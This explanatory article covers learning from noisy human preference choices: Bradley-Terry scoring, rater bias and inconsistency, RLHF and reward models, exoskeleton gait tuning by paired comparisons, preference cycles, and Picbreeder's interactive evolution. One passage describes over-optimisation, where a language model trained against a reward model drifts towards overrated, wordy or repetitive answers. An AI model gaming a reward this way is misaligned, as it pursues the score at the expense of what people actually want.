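# Learning from people's choices among model outputs when their judgement is noisy or inconsistent

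## How a choice between outputs becomes a training signal

Developers can use human choices to improve an AI system. People compare some of the system's outputs and pick the one they like best, and the developers train the system to produce more like it. The outputs can be chatbot answers, pictures, lines of code or a robot's walking gait. Developers rely on choices when they cannot write down what they want. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better, often even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

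Many users of AI products have supplied such choices without thinking much about it. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. The image generator Midjourney returns several pictures for each request, and its developer trains on the one the user selects. Other chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers so similar in content that it is hard to see a basis for choosing between them. People choose even in cases like this. They also choose carelessly, contradict themselves and are misled by the same things that mislead other people. Whether a system can still learn something good from their choices depends a great deal on which of these is happening.

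### One click, followed into a score

PRISM is a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. In one conversation, a person asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, uses this pair as its running example. Each answer is a candidate, meaning one of the outputs that a person or an automatic judge chooses from. Choosing the better of two candidates is a paired comparison.

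Suppose the person picks GPT-4's answer, which is correct because Zuma left office in 2018. The training data will contain only the question, the winner and the loser, not the reason for the choice. The person may have picked the winner because it was correct, or because it was longer, more polite or more cautious. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes every answer is wrong.

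Turning clicks into something a computer can optimise takes a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a hidden score r, and the chance that a person picks A over B depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scored output's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. These predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to the other outputs' scores.

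Fitting the scores to data means finding the scores that make the observed picks most probable. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on the same subject, derives the quantity that training minimises for each pick, −log P(winner over loser). Its slope shows that each click moves the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to how improbable the pick was under the current scores. If the two answers about South Africa start level, each score moves by 0.5 (times whatever step size the developer has set). If the scores already gave GPT-4's answer a 95% chance, a click for it would move them by only 0.05, while a click for Zuma would move them by 0.95 in the other direction.

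Suppose 100 people compare the two answers and 60 choose GPT-4's. The pushes in the two directions cancel when the predicted chance is 60%, which happens at a gap of about 0.4. If all 100 had agreed, there would be no such balance point, and the fitted gap would keep growing as long as training continued. The size of the gap comes entirely from how often people disagree, so the model needs some noise in the picks.

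Where people choose from more than two candidates, as with a set of pictures, the same idea becomes the Luce choice rule. The chance of picking candidate i out of K is

P(i) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(K)))

Three pictures with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get 67%, 24% and 9% of the picks. With K = 2, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit model and use it extensively (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*). If people rank all the candidates, the usual extension treats the ranking as a series of picks: the best of K, then the best of those left, and so on.

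Under the Luce rule, adding a third candidate never changes the odds between the other two. Suppose a picture of a castle and a picture of a beach each win half the time, and a second beach nearly identical to the first is added. Under the rule, each picture would then win a third of the time. But people who like castles would presumably keep picking the castle, so it would still win half the time and the two beaches would split the rest. Image generators often show near-copies like these.

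### What the rule takes for granted

One assumption is that everything people care about fits on a single scale. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what has to go into that one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the influence of how the question was framed. The standard version also uses the same scale for everybody. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in raters' expertise, attention and values can bias the scores.

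The scores must also be stable. An answer that scores 2 today must score 2 tomorrow, whichever rival it is compared with and however the question is worded. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the classical conditions for a single utility number hold here, since preferences shift during and after labelling.

The remaining assumption is that errors are independent. The fitting procedure multiplies the probabilities of all the picks together, as one would for separate coin tosses. A hundred picks by people who were all misled in the same way therefore count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

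When the assumptions do hold, the method works well. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated a rater who obeyed the Luce rule exactly and whose preferences over numbers between −10 and 10 had two peaks. After 32,768 simulated choices between random pairs, a small neural network had recovered both peaks, even though each choice was noisy. In the same paper, models were badly tuned when the simulated raters followed a different rule from the one the developer assumed.

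The fitting procedure gives no warning when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it settles on the Bradley-Terry scores whose predictions come closest to the real choice frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appeared in the data. It therefore always produces an answer, even for a perfect cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which it scores as a three-way tie. Because of the weighting, whoever decides which candidates people compare has some influence over the scores.

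### Four faults of judgement

**Random error** is a mistake unconnected with other mistakes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues gave the example, retold by Collins on a blog, of a noisy bathroom scale that shows a different reading each time you step on it. A rater who misreads a line or hits the wrong button is noisy in the same way. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to include such errors in the formula, which is to multiply the score gap by a number for the rater's reliability. At a gap of 1, a rater with reliability 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, a rater with reliability 0.4 does so 60% of the time, and a rater with reliability 0 does so 50% of the time. Carelessness moves the figure towards 50% but never below it.

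**Systematic bias** is error in the same direction each time, like a scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist. Lambert lists length, flattery and the opening words as features of chatbot answers that bias raters in this way.

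Bias, unlike carelessness, enters the formula as an addition to the score. Suppose the better of two answers scores 0.4 higher, so that people would pick it 60% of the time. If the worse answer is longer, and the typical rater values the extra length at 0.8, the net gap becomes −0.4 and people pick the better answer only 40% of the time.

Noise and bias can easily occur together. Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* gives the example of criminal courts. A court system is noisy if judges give sentences anywhere from a month to seven years for the same crime, and it is also biased if they are consistently too harsh on certain types of crime.

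**Inconsistency** means choices that no single fixed ranking can explain. For example, someone picks a comedy over a documentary for tonight, then gives the documentary more stars. Psychologists have called this pattern preference reversal since the 1970s. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether rater data contains real preferences, discusses it alongside a 1981 finding about wording. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, though the two figures are equivalent.

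One reversal proves little, though, because a rater with a steady but weak preference, who picks A 60% of the time, will give different answers to the same question on two occasions 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) through random error alone. Reversals are a concern when they occur systematically with changes such as different wording, a different order of candidates or a switch from picking to rating.

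**Unformed preference** is the state of a person who answers without having had a view, or who forms one while answering, as someone might when choosing between two near-identical white paints. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people were asked the same political questions months apart and, on several issues, gave close to random answers. They had answered out of politeness, without holding an opinion. The paper separates these non-attitudes, which contain no information about what anyone values, from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference contains some information because it shows which considerations mattered to the person at that moment, but different ones might come to mind at another time.

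Wu tested how firmly people hold their preferences between chatbot answers. Fifty participants compared pairs of answers and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that explained the link with Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

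This is weaker evidence that the participants had no real preferences than it first appears, because they no longer had the two answers side by side, and a person can choose for a decent reason and forget the details a minute later. Some of the written explanations matched the original pick, so those participants remembered something about it even though they raised no objection. The experiment does show that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor way to check whether the choices were sound.

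### Why more picks help, and when they do not

Let three people judge the same pair, each with a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). That adds up to 65%, a little better than one person alone. The same sum for larger groups, and for people who are right only 40% of the time, gives this:

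| Number of picks | Majority right, if each pick is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each pick is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Collecting more choices averages out random error but reinforces systematic bias. The majority of 101 independent judges is almost always right if each judge is right about 60% of the time, and almost always wrong if each is right about 40% of the time. The vote typically splits about 61 to 40 in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the count whether the majority is right. A developer who knew that the choices leaned the wrong way could reverse them, but usually nobody knows, or the lean affects only some pairs.

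The improvement also depends on people judging independently. If 100 of the 101 people copied the first one, the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single person.

Reversals in people's picks average out if they are random, but if they follow the wording of the question, the majority picks whichever output the wording favours. Wu argues that, for constructed preferences in general, pooling more answers reduces random noise but not errors that the question itself produces. If 101 people have no view at all and choose at random between two outputs, one output still wins, by about eight votes on average. Ghafouri and colleagues do not think that all rater data has these problems. They say that disagreement is mostly random error, and pooling recovers the signal, when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views and can express them without distortion.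 They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably meet these conditions.

In practice a developer rarely collects 101 picks on one pair, and often collects only one. The averaging then happens across pairs. Thousands of comparisons between correct and incorrect answers serve as repeated votes on correctness, as do thousands between long and short answers for length.

### From scores to a changed system

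That averaging depends on a reward model to connect one pair with another. A reward model is trained on human choices to predict which output people would prefer. Developers commonly build one by replacing a language model's final layer with one that produces a single number. They train it on pairs until the chosen outputs tend to score higher than the rejected ones, after which it can score answers that no person has seen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train a language model. In the usual sequence, which Liu and colleagues describe, the developer first trains a language model to imitate good answers written by people, then fits a reward model to paired comparisons of the language model's own answers. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Some newer methods,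 such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but they keep the Bradley-Terry assumption.

The reward model is only an estimate, and training against it carries a risk that merely consulting it does not. The language model moves towards whatever scores highest, including answers the reward model has overrated, and it can start producing kinds of text that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy and stylistically overblown answers that score well but that people dislike. Over-optimisation means pushing a measured score up until true quality stops rising or falls. The standard precaution is to maximise the average score minus a penalty, which is τ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. A large τ keeps the model close to that starting point,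 but it also limits how much the model can gain from sound comparisons.

Best-of-n does not change the model. The system generates n candidates for the same request and keeps the one that a judge, human or automatic, ranks highest. If the judge never erred, the best of four would on average beat 80% of what the model produces, and the best of sixteen about 94%. If the judge is flawed, a larger n also makes the system more likely to select a candidate the judge overrates. The choice does not affect later requests unless the developer trains on the winners, a variant Lambert calls rejection sampling. Curation means keeping only the selected outputs, usually as data for the next model.

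In both curation and repeated RLHF, a model produces candidates, people choose among them, and their choices shape the next model, which produces the next candidates. Dumoulin and colleagues describe this cycle, with fresh feedback in every round, as the usual way of running RLHF. Each new model needs new comparisons because models' outputs differ, and Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the candidates come from the model being trained or a close relative. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2, its 2023 language model, in 14 stages. But repeating the cycle also means that people in later rounds can judge only the kinds of outputs the model still produces after earlier rounds.

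A loop of this kind converges if, over repeated rounds, it settles on a stable output or a stable mix of outputs. In an idealised case, a model writes in two styles, formal and chatty, half the time each. People see random pairs and pick the chatty answer 60% of the time when the styles differ, and the next model reproduces exactly the mix of styles among the winners. Chatty answers make up 55% of the output after one round, 60% after two and 91% after eleven, and the share keeps climbing towards 100%, so a mild preference leads to nearly uniform output. The arithmetic is the same whether chatty answers are better or people just share a bias towards them, so convergence alone is not evidence of quality.

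Drift is change over the rounds that comes from chance, bias or the system's own influence instead of from what people want. If nobody in the example cared about style, every pick between the two would be a coin toss. The mix would stay at half and half on average, but in any actual round one style would win a few more tosses than the other, and the next model would start from that new mix. With few picks per round, one style could disappear. People could not bring it back through their picks, because it would no longer be among the candidates.

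## Fitting an exoskeleton's walk to its wearer by paired comparisons

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears over their limbs. Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft, moves the wearer's legs with 12 motorised joints and is designed for people whose legs are paralysed. It uses precomputed gaits that differ in features such as step length and step duration. Wearers can feel whether a gait suits them but can't easily give it a numerical score. Measuring the energy they burn doesn't help, because Atalante moves their legs for them.

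This is close to the simplest case of learning from choices. One person makes all the choices, so there are no conflicting tastes to average, and the gaits come from a fixed library, so a gait that loses an early comparison stays available.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019), three able-bodied people walked in the Atalante exoskeleton while an algorithm called CoSpar searched 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each person tried 20 gaits. After each one, they said whether they liked it more or less than the one before, because people had trouble remembering more than two at once. They could also ask for a longer or shorter step, which CoSpar recorded as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried.

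As a check, each person then walked with the step lengths that CoSpar had scored highest, average and lowest, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them as CoSpar predicted. Random rankings would all match its predictions one time in 216, although telling the best gait from the worst is an easy test.

### How the search works

Like the Bradley-Terry model, CoSpar assumes that each gait has a hidden score. But it keeps a probability distribution over all the scores rather than the single estimate of each that ordinary fitting gives. This kind of search is called preferential Bayesian optimisation.

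The starting distribution is a Gaussian process, in which every score follows a bell curve and similar gaits tend to have similar scores. With CoSpar's settings, the scores of neighbouring step lengths (about 7 millimetres apart) have a correlation of roughly 0.97, while the scores of the shortest and longest steps are almost independent. Comparing two gaits therefore also changes the estimated scores of gaits nobody has tried.

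To propose a gait, CoSpar draws one complete set of scores at random from the distribution and selects the gait that scores highest in that draw. Gaits with uncertain scores come top in some draws and so get a trial, while gaits that are almost certainly poor rarely do. The wearer walks, compares the gait with the previous one, and CoSpar updates the distribution by Bayes' rule:

P(scores, given the picks) ∝ P(picks, given the scores) × P(scores)

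Suppose the short step scores either 1 higher or 1 lower than the long one, and both are equally likely at first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one pick for the short step raises the probability that it is better to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 95%. If the wearer then picks the long step by mistake, the probability falls only to 88%, and later answers can raise it again.

### Six parameters and harder tests

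Six gait parameters with ten values each give a million possible gaits, too many for CoSpar to update after every trial. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) solved this with LineCoSpar. In each round, LineCoSpar draws a random line through its current best guess and considers only the gaits on that line and those that already have feedback.

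Six able-bodied volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton tried 30 gaits each, in about an hour of testing. Without announcing it, the researchers then had each volunteer compare LineCoSpar's predicted best gait with four random ones. The predicted gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four volunteers chose it every time, one three times out of four, and one only once.

Coin tosses would produce 20 or more wins out of 24 less than one time in a thousand, so LineCoSpar clearly learned something. But beating random gaits is a weak test. The best of five random gaits, picked by an error-free judge, would on average beat five out of six new random gaits, which is the same success rate. This comparison is a little harsh on LineCoSpar, because the volunteers' final picks were noisy too, and even an ideal gait would have lost some of them. For the volunteer who chose the predicted gait once, four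 comparisons are too few to tell a failed search from noisy picks.

The volunteers also preferred different walks. Tucker and colleagues tried to predict the volunteers' picks from formulas for balance. One formula, which favours keeping the body's weight close to the point of support, predicted all of the fifth volunteer's picks but only half of the first's. Another, which favours a more dynamic walk, predicted all of the first volunteer's picks but only an eighth of the fifth's. A single score averaged over both people would have been a poor match for at least one of them.

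Searching for the best gait reveals little about the rest of the library. To map the whole library, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, asked three non-disabled people to rate 40 gaits each, from "very bad" to "good", and to compare consecutive ones. For the last ten gaits, most predictions were within one category of the person's actual rating, a lenient standard on a four-category scale. The ratings were very noisy, and the researchers suspected that the order of the gaits had biased them. They had expected ratings to be noisier than comparisons because consistent rating requires remembering every earlier gait. They also said that firm conclusions would require tests with people who have paraplegia, the group Atalante is for.

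Later projects applied similar methods to other devices, and *POLAR* (2022) collected several of the algorithms in an open-source toolbox. *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit* (2025) used forced choices, in which the wearer has to pick one of each pair. The University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* describes an ankle exoskeleton whose neural network learned from earlier users' choices, so tuning for a new user doesn't start from scratch.

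The most recent of these studies, *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton for five able-bodied people, in runs of 20 comparisons that took about 21 minutes each. Wearers then preferred the tuned setting to a random one 90.7% of the time, about as often as an error-free judge would prefer the best of ten random settings to another random one. The paper gives the number of these checks per run as two in one place and five in another. Walking with the tuned setting took 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than walking with the device switched off, but only 8.6% to 13.0% less than walking without it.

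The search may not need an algorithm. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 people use a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton. The participants settled on a setting in about 11 minutes on average and used 16.6% less energy than with the motors providing no assistance. The comparison with algorithm-run tuning is imperfect because the devices differ and this one had fewer parameters to adjust. Shifting any one timing by up to 8% of a stride did not significantly change the energy saving, so there may be a broad range of good settings that either method can find.

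Schäfer and colleagues also cite a study in which people's energy use kept falling with practice until they had walked in an exoskeleton for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. Wearers choosing during their first hour are probably still learning to walk in the device. Their preferences could change as they improve, but the algorithms above all assume fixed scores.

### Dueling bandits and regret

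The general problem is known as dueling bandits, after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. In each round an algorithm picks two options and observes only which one wins. The algorithm should find the best option without spending too many rounds on poor ones.

Regret measures the cost of the search. Liu, Li and colleagues define it for a round with candidates a and b as

regret = 2 × f(best) − f(a) − f(b)

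where f is the hidden score. If the best gait scores 3 and the candidates score 2 and 1.5, the regret is 2.5. It reaches zero only when both candidates are as good as the best. For a wearer, regret amounts to time spent walking in worse gaits. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round approaches zero as the search goes on. It can still make mistakes, but they become rare or small.

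Noise makes this slow. In the earlier majority-vote example, it took about 100 independent picks to identify a 60% favourite with 98% reliability, and halving the favourite's margin roughly quadruples that number. If there is a consistent ranking and errors are random, total regret can still grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds under a good algorithm.

That result is for a short list of separate options. For a continuous range of settings, Liu, Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, average regret after T comparisons is at most proportional to

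√(β × (log T)^(d+1) / T)

where d is the number of parameters and β controls how much the algorithm explores. This does approach zero, but not soon enough to matter here. With six parameters, and ignoring β and the constants, the bound is about 10 after 20 comparisons and doesn't fall below 1 until about two billion. Scores in their model typically vary by about 1, so the theorem offers no assurance about a 20-comparison run. The case for short searches is experimental, and depends on similar settings really feeling similar.

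### Perturb, compare, step

A search can also do without a distribution over scores. In December 2025, three researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published a method that keeps only its current setting. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, describe each round as follows:

1. Choose a random direction u and make a second candidate by moving the current setting x a small distance δ that way.
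2. Ask which of the two is better.
3. Step towards the second candidate if it won, or the opposite way if it lost.

The step is the same length whether the winner was slightly or far better, because a comparison doesn't show the size of the difference. Over many rounds, steps in helpful directions outnumber the others.

The proof assumes that a hidden cost exists and varies smoothly, with its curvature never exceeding a limit L. Each evaluation can include random error, but the variance of the cost and of its slope must have a limit. If the step size shrinks as 1/√T, the average slope over T rounds is then at most proportional to

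1/√T + σ + σ_f

where σ is the noise in the slope and σ_f the noise in the cost itself. A small average slope means that the search spends most of its time where the cost is nearly flat. That could be the best setting, but it could also be a merely local optimum or a plateau. The noise terms don't shrink with more rounds, so the guarantee stops at a noise floor.

The last inequality in the proof also contains a term, L × δ, that is missing from the stated rate and doesn't vanish while δ stays fixed. This term matters for choosing δ because it shrinks as δ gets smaller, while another term, 4σ_f/δ, grows. Noise hides the difference between candidates that are too close together, but comparing candidates that are too far apart gives little information about the slope at the current setting. The sum of the two terms is smallest at δ = 2√(σ_f/L).

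Some systematic biases would do little harm here. If a wearer consistently favoured whichever gait came second, the bias would push in a different random direction each round and roughly cancel out. But a bias towards a feature of the gait, such as slowness, would not cancel out, and the method would follow it as if it were a real preference.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulation, without human participants. The simulated control system had only one adjustable number, so the random direction was just up or down. Every run started close to the known optimum. The method converged about as fast as one that could see the actual costs, though the number kept fluctuating after the cost had levelled off. The test shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not that people's choices satisfy those assumptions.

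### When choices go round in a circle

All of these methods assume hidden scores, which rule out cycles. Suppose a wearer ranks three gaits in the order A, B, C for comfort, B, C, A for balance and C, A, B for speed. For each comparison, the wearer judges by one of these criteria, each equally likely to come to mind, and mistakenly chooses the lower-ranked gait one time in five. A ranks above B on two of the three criteria, so it wins 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 60% of the time. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time.

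There is now no best gait to measure regret against. A search that keeps a gait until another beats it will keep switching, and the gait it ends with depends on when it stops.

A winner can be defined in several ways for such data. The Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time, and this cycle has none. The Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating the other options. Each gait here beats one alternative 60% of the time and the other 40%, so all three average 50% and tie. The von Neumann winner, which always exists, is a lottery over the options that wins at least half the time, on average, against any option. Here it gives each gait a one-third chance.

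The definitions can give different winners even without a cycle. Suppose X beats each of Y and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 95% of the time. X is the Condorcet winner, but Y has the higher Borda average, 70% against X's 55%.

| Definition | A, B and C in a cycle | X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | None | X |
| Borda winner | Three-way tie | Y |
| von Neumann winner | Each a third of the time | X every time |
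| Highest Bradley-Terry score, with equal numbers of comparisons | Three-way tie | Y |

When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit orders options by their total wins, so it agrees with Borda. For X, Y and Z, it predicts that Y would beat X 61% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. A developer training on those scores would favour Y, although people choose X over Y more often.

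Unequal numbers of comparisons can produce a ranking that the preferences themselves don't support. If the data for the cycle contain ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, even though C beats A 60% of the time. This happens because the fit weights each pair by how often it is compared, as Pukdee and colleagues proved.

The same paper gives a condition for hidden scores to exist, which leads to a check for cycles. If scores exist, the odds around any loop multiply to 1, because the score gaps add up to zero. In the cycle, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. Pukdee and colleagues also show that scores always exist if winners and losers come independently from two pools. They warn that the model may not fit when someone makes the winner by editing the loser.

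More data doesn't make up for a model that fits the choices badly. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points when they didn't. Accuracy also depends on how well the comparisons cover the differences that the scores will later be used to judge. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on SHP gave 78% accuracy, against 74% for HH-RLHF, which had larger score gaps but covered the test comparisons less well.

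### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which avoids giving each answer a single score. Its preference model takes two answers together and predicts how often people would choose one over the other, so it can represent a cycle of preferences. Training then aims for a language model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model. This is the von Neumann winner, with the language model's random outputs as the lottery. In game theory it is a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two competing players can do better by changing strategy.

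If a model trained only against its latest version, it could cycle from A to C to B and back to A. The researchers' algorithm therefore trains it against a blend of its current version and the model it started from. They prove that this converges to an equilibrium of a modified game with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Whether an equilibrium is the right target depends on what the choices are for. Borda has the advantage of counting the size of a victory, and Y's 95% against Z may reflect something people care about. But the Borda winner also depends on which options are on the list. If Z is dropped, the Borda winner changes to X even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y, whereas the equilibrium is X with or without Z.

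A lottery is easier to justify for a chatbot with many users than for one exoskeleton wearer, who may not want their walk to keep changing. Nash learning also treats the choice frequencies as accurate, so any systematic bias in them carries over to the equilibrium.

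## Breeding pictures with no target in mind: Picbreeder

The exoskeleton searches assume that some gait suits the wearer best and try to find it. Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, let people breed pictures without setting them a goal. Users picked pictures they liked, the site produced variations, and users picked again. By the time the site closed, around 2016, they had published about 10,000 pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and a sports car.

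Picbreeder uses interactive evolutionary computation, or interactive evolution. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates with a formula, keeps the best and makes randomly altered copies of them, which become the next population. In interactive evolution, a person's choices replace the formula. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the idea in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* with Biomorphs, a program that drew small branching figures. The user chose a figure, the program drew its mutated offspring, and the user chose again. Others have since used interactive evolution to improvise jazz, fit hearing aids and draw crime suspects from a witness's memory.

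### Fatigue and the one-bit answer

People quickly get tired of judging candidates. Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, put the usual limits at 10 to 20 candidates per generation and 10 to 20 generations. Automated evolution can run for thousands of generations with much larger populations.

A click also carries little information. If users click the pictures they like, each picture gets one bit, chosen or not, so a picture the user loves gets the same mark as one that was slightly better than the rest. Takagi and Pallez call the lost detail quantisation noise, and even a judge who never made a mistake would produce it. Choosing one picture out of 15 conveys at most log₂(15), or about 3.9 bits. Twenty such choices convey at most about 78 bits, roughly as much as ten characters of plain text.

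Takagi and Pallez proposed showing users pairs of candidates instead of a whole grid, which is easier for them. They tested the idea on simulated users with 16 candidates per generation. Their method began to outperform the alternatives after about 10 generations on a simple task, but only after about 40 on harder ones, by which point most real users would have stopped.

Many people can also share the work, but pooling their votes is slow. The Living Image Project, an online art experiment that began in 2006, collected 300 votes before producing each new generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had completed 25 generations, and voters with different tastes had no way to agree on a direction. Picbreeder instead let each user choose their own direction.

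### How Picbreeder draws and breeds

Each picture on Picbreeder has its own small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's brightness, plus its colour if the user wants colour. Repeating this for every point draws the picture. The nodes apply simple mathematical functions. A sine function produces repeating stripes, while a bell curve applied to x produces a vertical band that fades equally to the left and right. Feeding one function into another gives more complicated shapes that keep some of this regularity.

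In *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), the user sees 15 pictures and selects between one and 14 of them as parents. The program mutates the parents' networks, and mixes them if there are several, to make the next 15. Mutations change the strengths of connections at random or add new nodes and connections, so networks start with one hidden node and five connections and grow over the generations. An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) manages this growth.

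Once satisfied, the user publishes the picture, and anyone else can continue evolving it, which the site calls branching. Branching addressed fatigue by spreading the work over many short sessions. The median session lasted 11 generations, but the average published picture had 151 generations of ancestry, spread over about ten earlier sessions. The community was smaller than one might assume from these numbers, since one user had published over 2,500 of the roughly 7,500 pictures on the site by August 2010.

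Published pictures also stayed available, so a Picbreeder user could always go back to one that everybody else had ignored. In the earlier example of a model with a formal and a chatty style, by contrast, a style that disappeared from the output could not return.

The users' picks made a difference. When Secretan and colleagues evolved some networks with random selection for similar numbers of generations, the pictures had smooth shapes and symmetries but didn't look like anything recognizable.

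Kenneth Stanley, the University of Central Florida computer scientist whose group built the site, drew a stronger lesson from one of his own sessions. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), he was evolving a picture that resembled an alien's face when the eyes happened to move down and began to look like wheels. He pursued that resemblance and ended up with a picture of a sports car. He thought that if he had set out to breed a car, he might never have started from an alien.

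### Re-creating six pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this hunch in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They took six pictures that Picbreeder users had already evolved and tried to evolve them again with the site's own algorithm. A formula replaced the human user and favoured the candidates that looked most like the target. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and ran the algorithm 20 times for each picture, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

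The formula compared the brightness of each pixel, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, with the target's. Each difference d became 1 − exp(−5d), so that small differences counted for relatively more. With E as the average of these values, a candidate's score was

score = 1 − E²

A run succeeded if its score exceeded 0.75. The paper equates this threshold with an average error of 5.75%, but that figure is correct only if the square is left out of the formula. The formula as printed allows a uniform error of about 13.9%. The successful copies may have been less accurate than the paper states, though a lenient threshold would make the failures more striking.

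| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Generations users took | Connections in new networks (average) | Connections in users' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

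The lineage that led to the Skull took 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110 candidates. Each automated run tried 4.5 million candidates without finding it. Complexity doesn't fully explain which targets the automated runs failed to find, because the Warp's original network had fewer connections than the Eye's, and users had reached the Warp in only five generations.

Woolley and Stanley explain the failures in terms of stepping stones, the intermediate pictures on the way to a result. The Skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users kept them because they were appealing in their own right. A formula that rewards resemblance to a skull would have rejected them. Researchers call such a formula deceptive because the changes it rewards lead away from the route that reaches the target.

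They argue that the successful re-creations were poor too. A search rewarded for each small improvement to part of the picture will add a bit of network for that part, then another bit for the next. The re-created Crescents looked like the original but needed almost four times as many connections.

### Was the target to blame?

The formula might explain the failures, since pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor measure of resemblance. A perfect skull shifted slightly to one side would score badly. Woolley and Stanley tested whether their formula could guide a search at all by supplying the correct wiring for the Simple picture, which left only five connection strengths to tune, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argued that a better measure of resemblance to a skull would make the search worse, because it would penalise the doughnut and the dish even more. Stanley repeated this argument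 in workshop slides.

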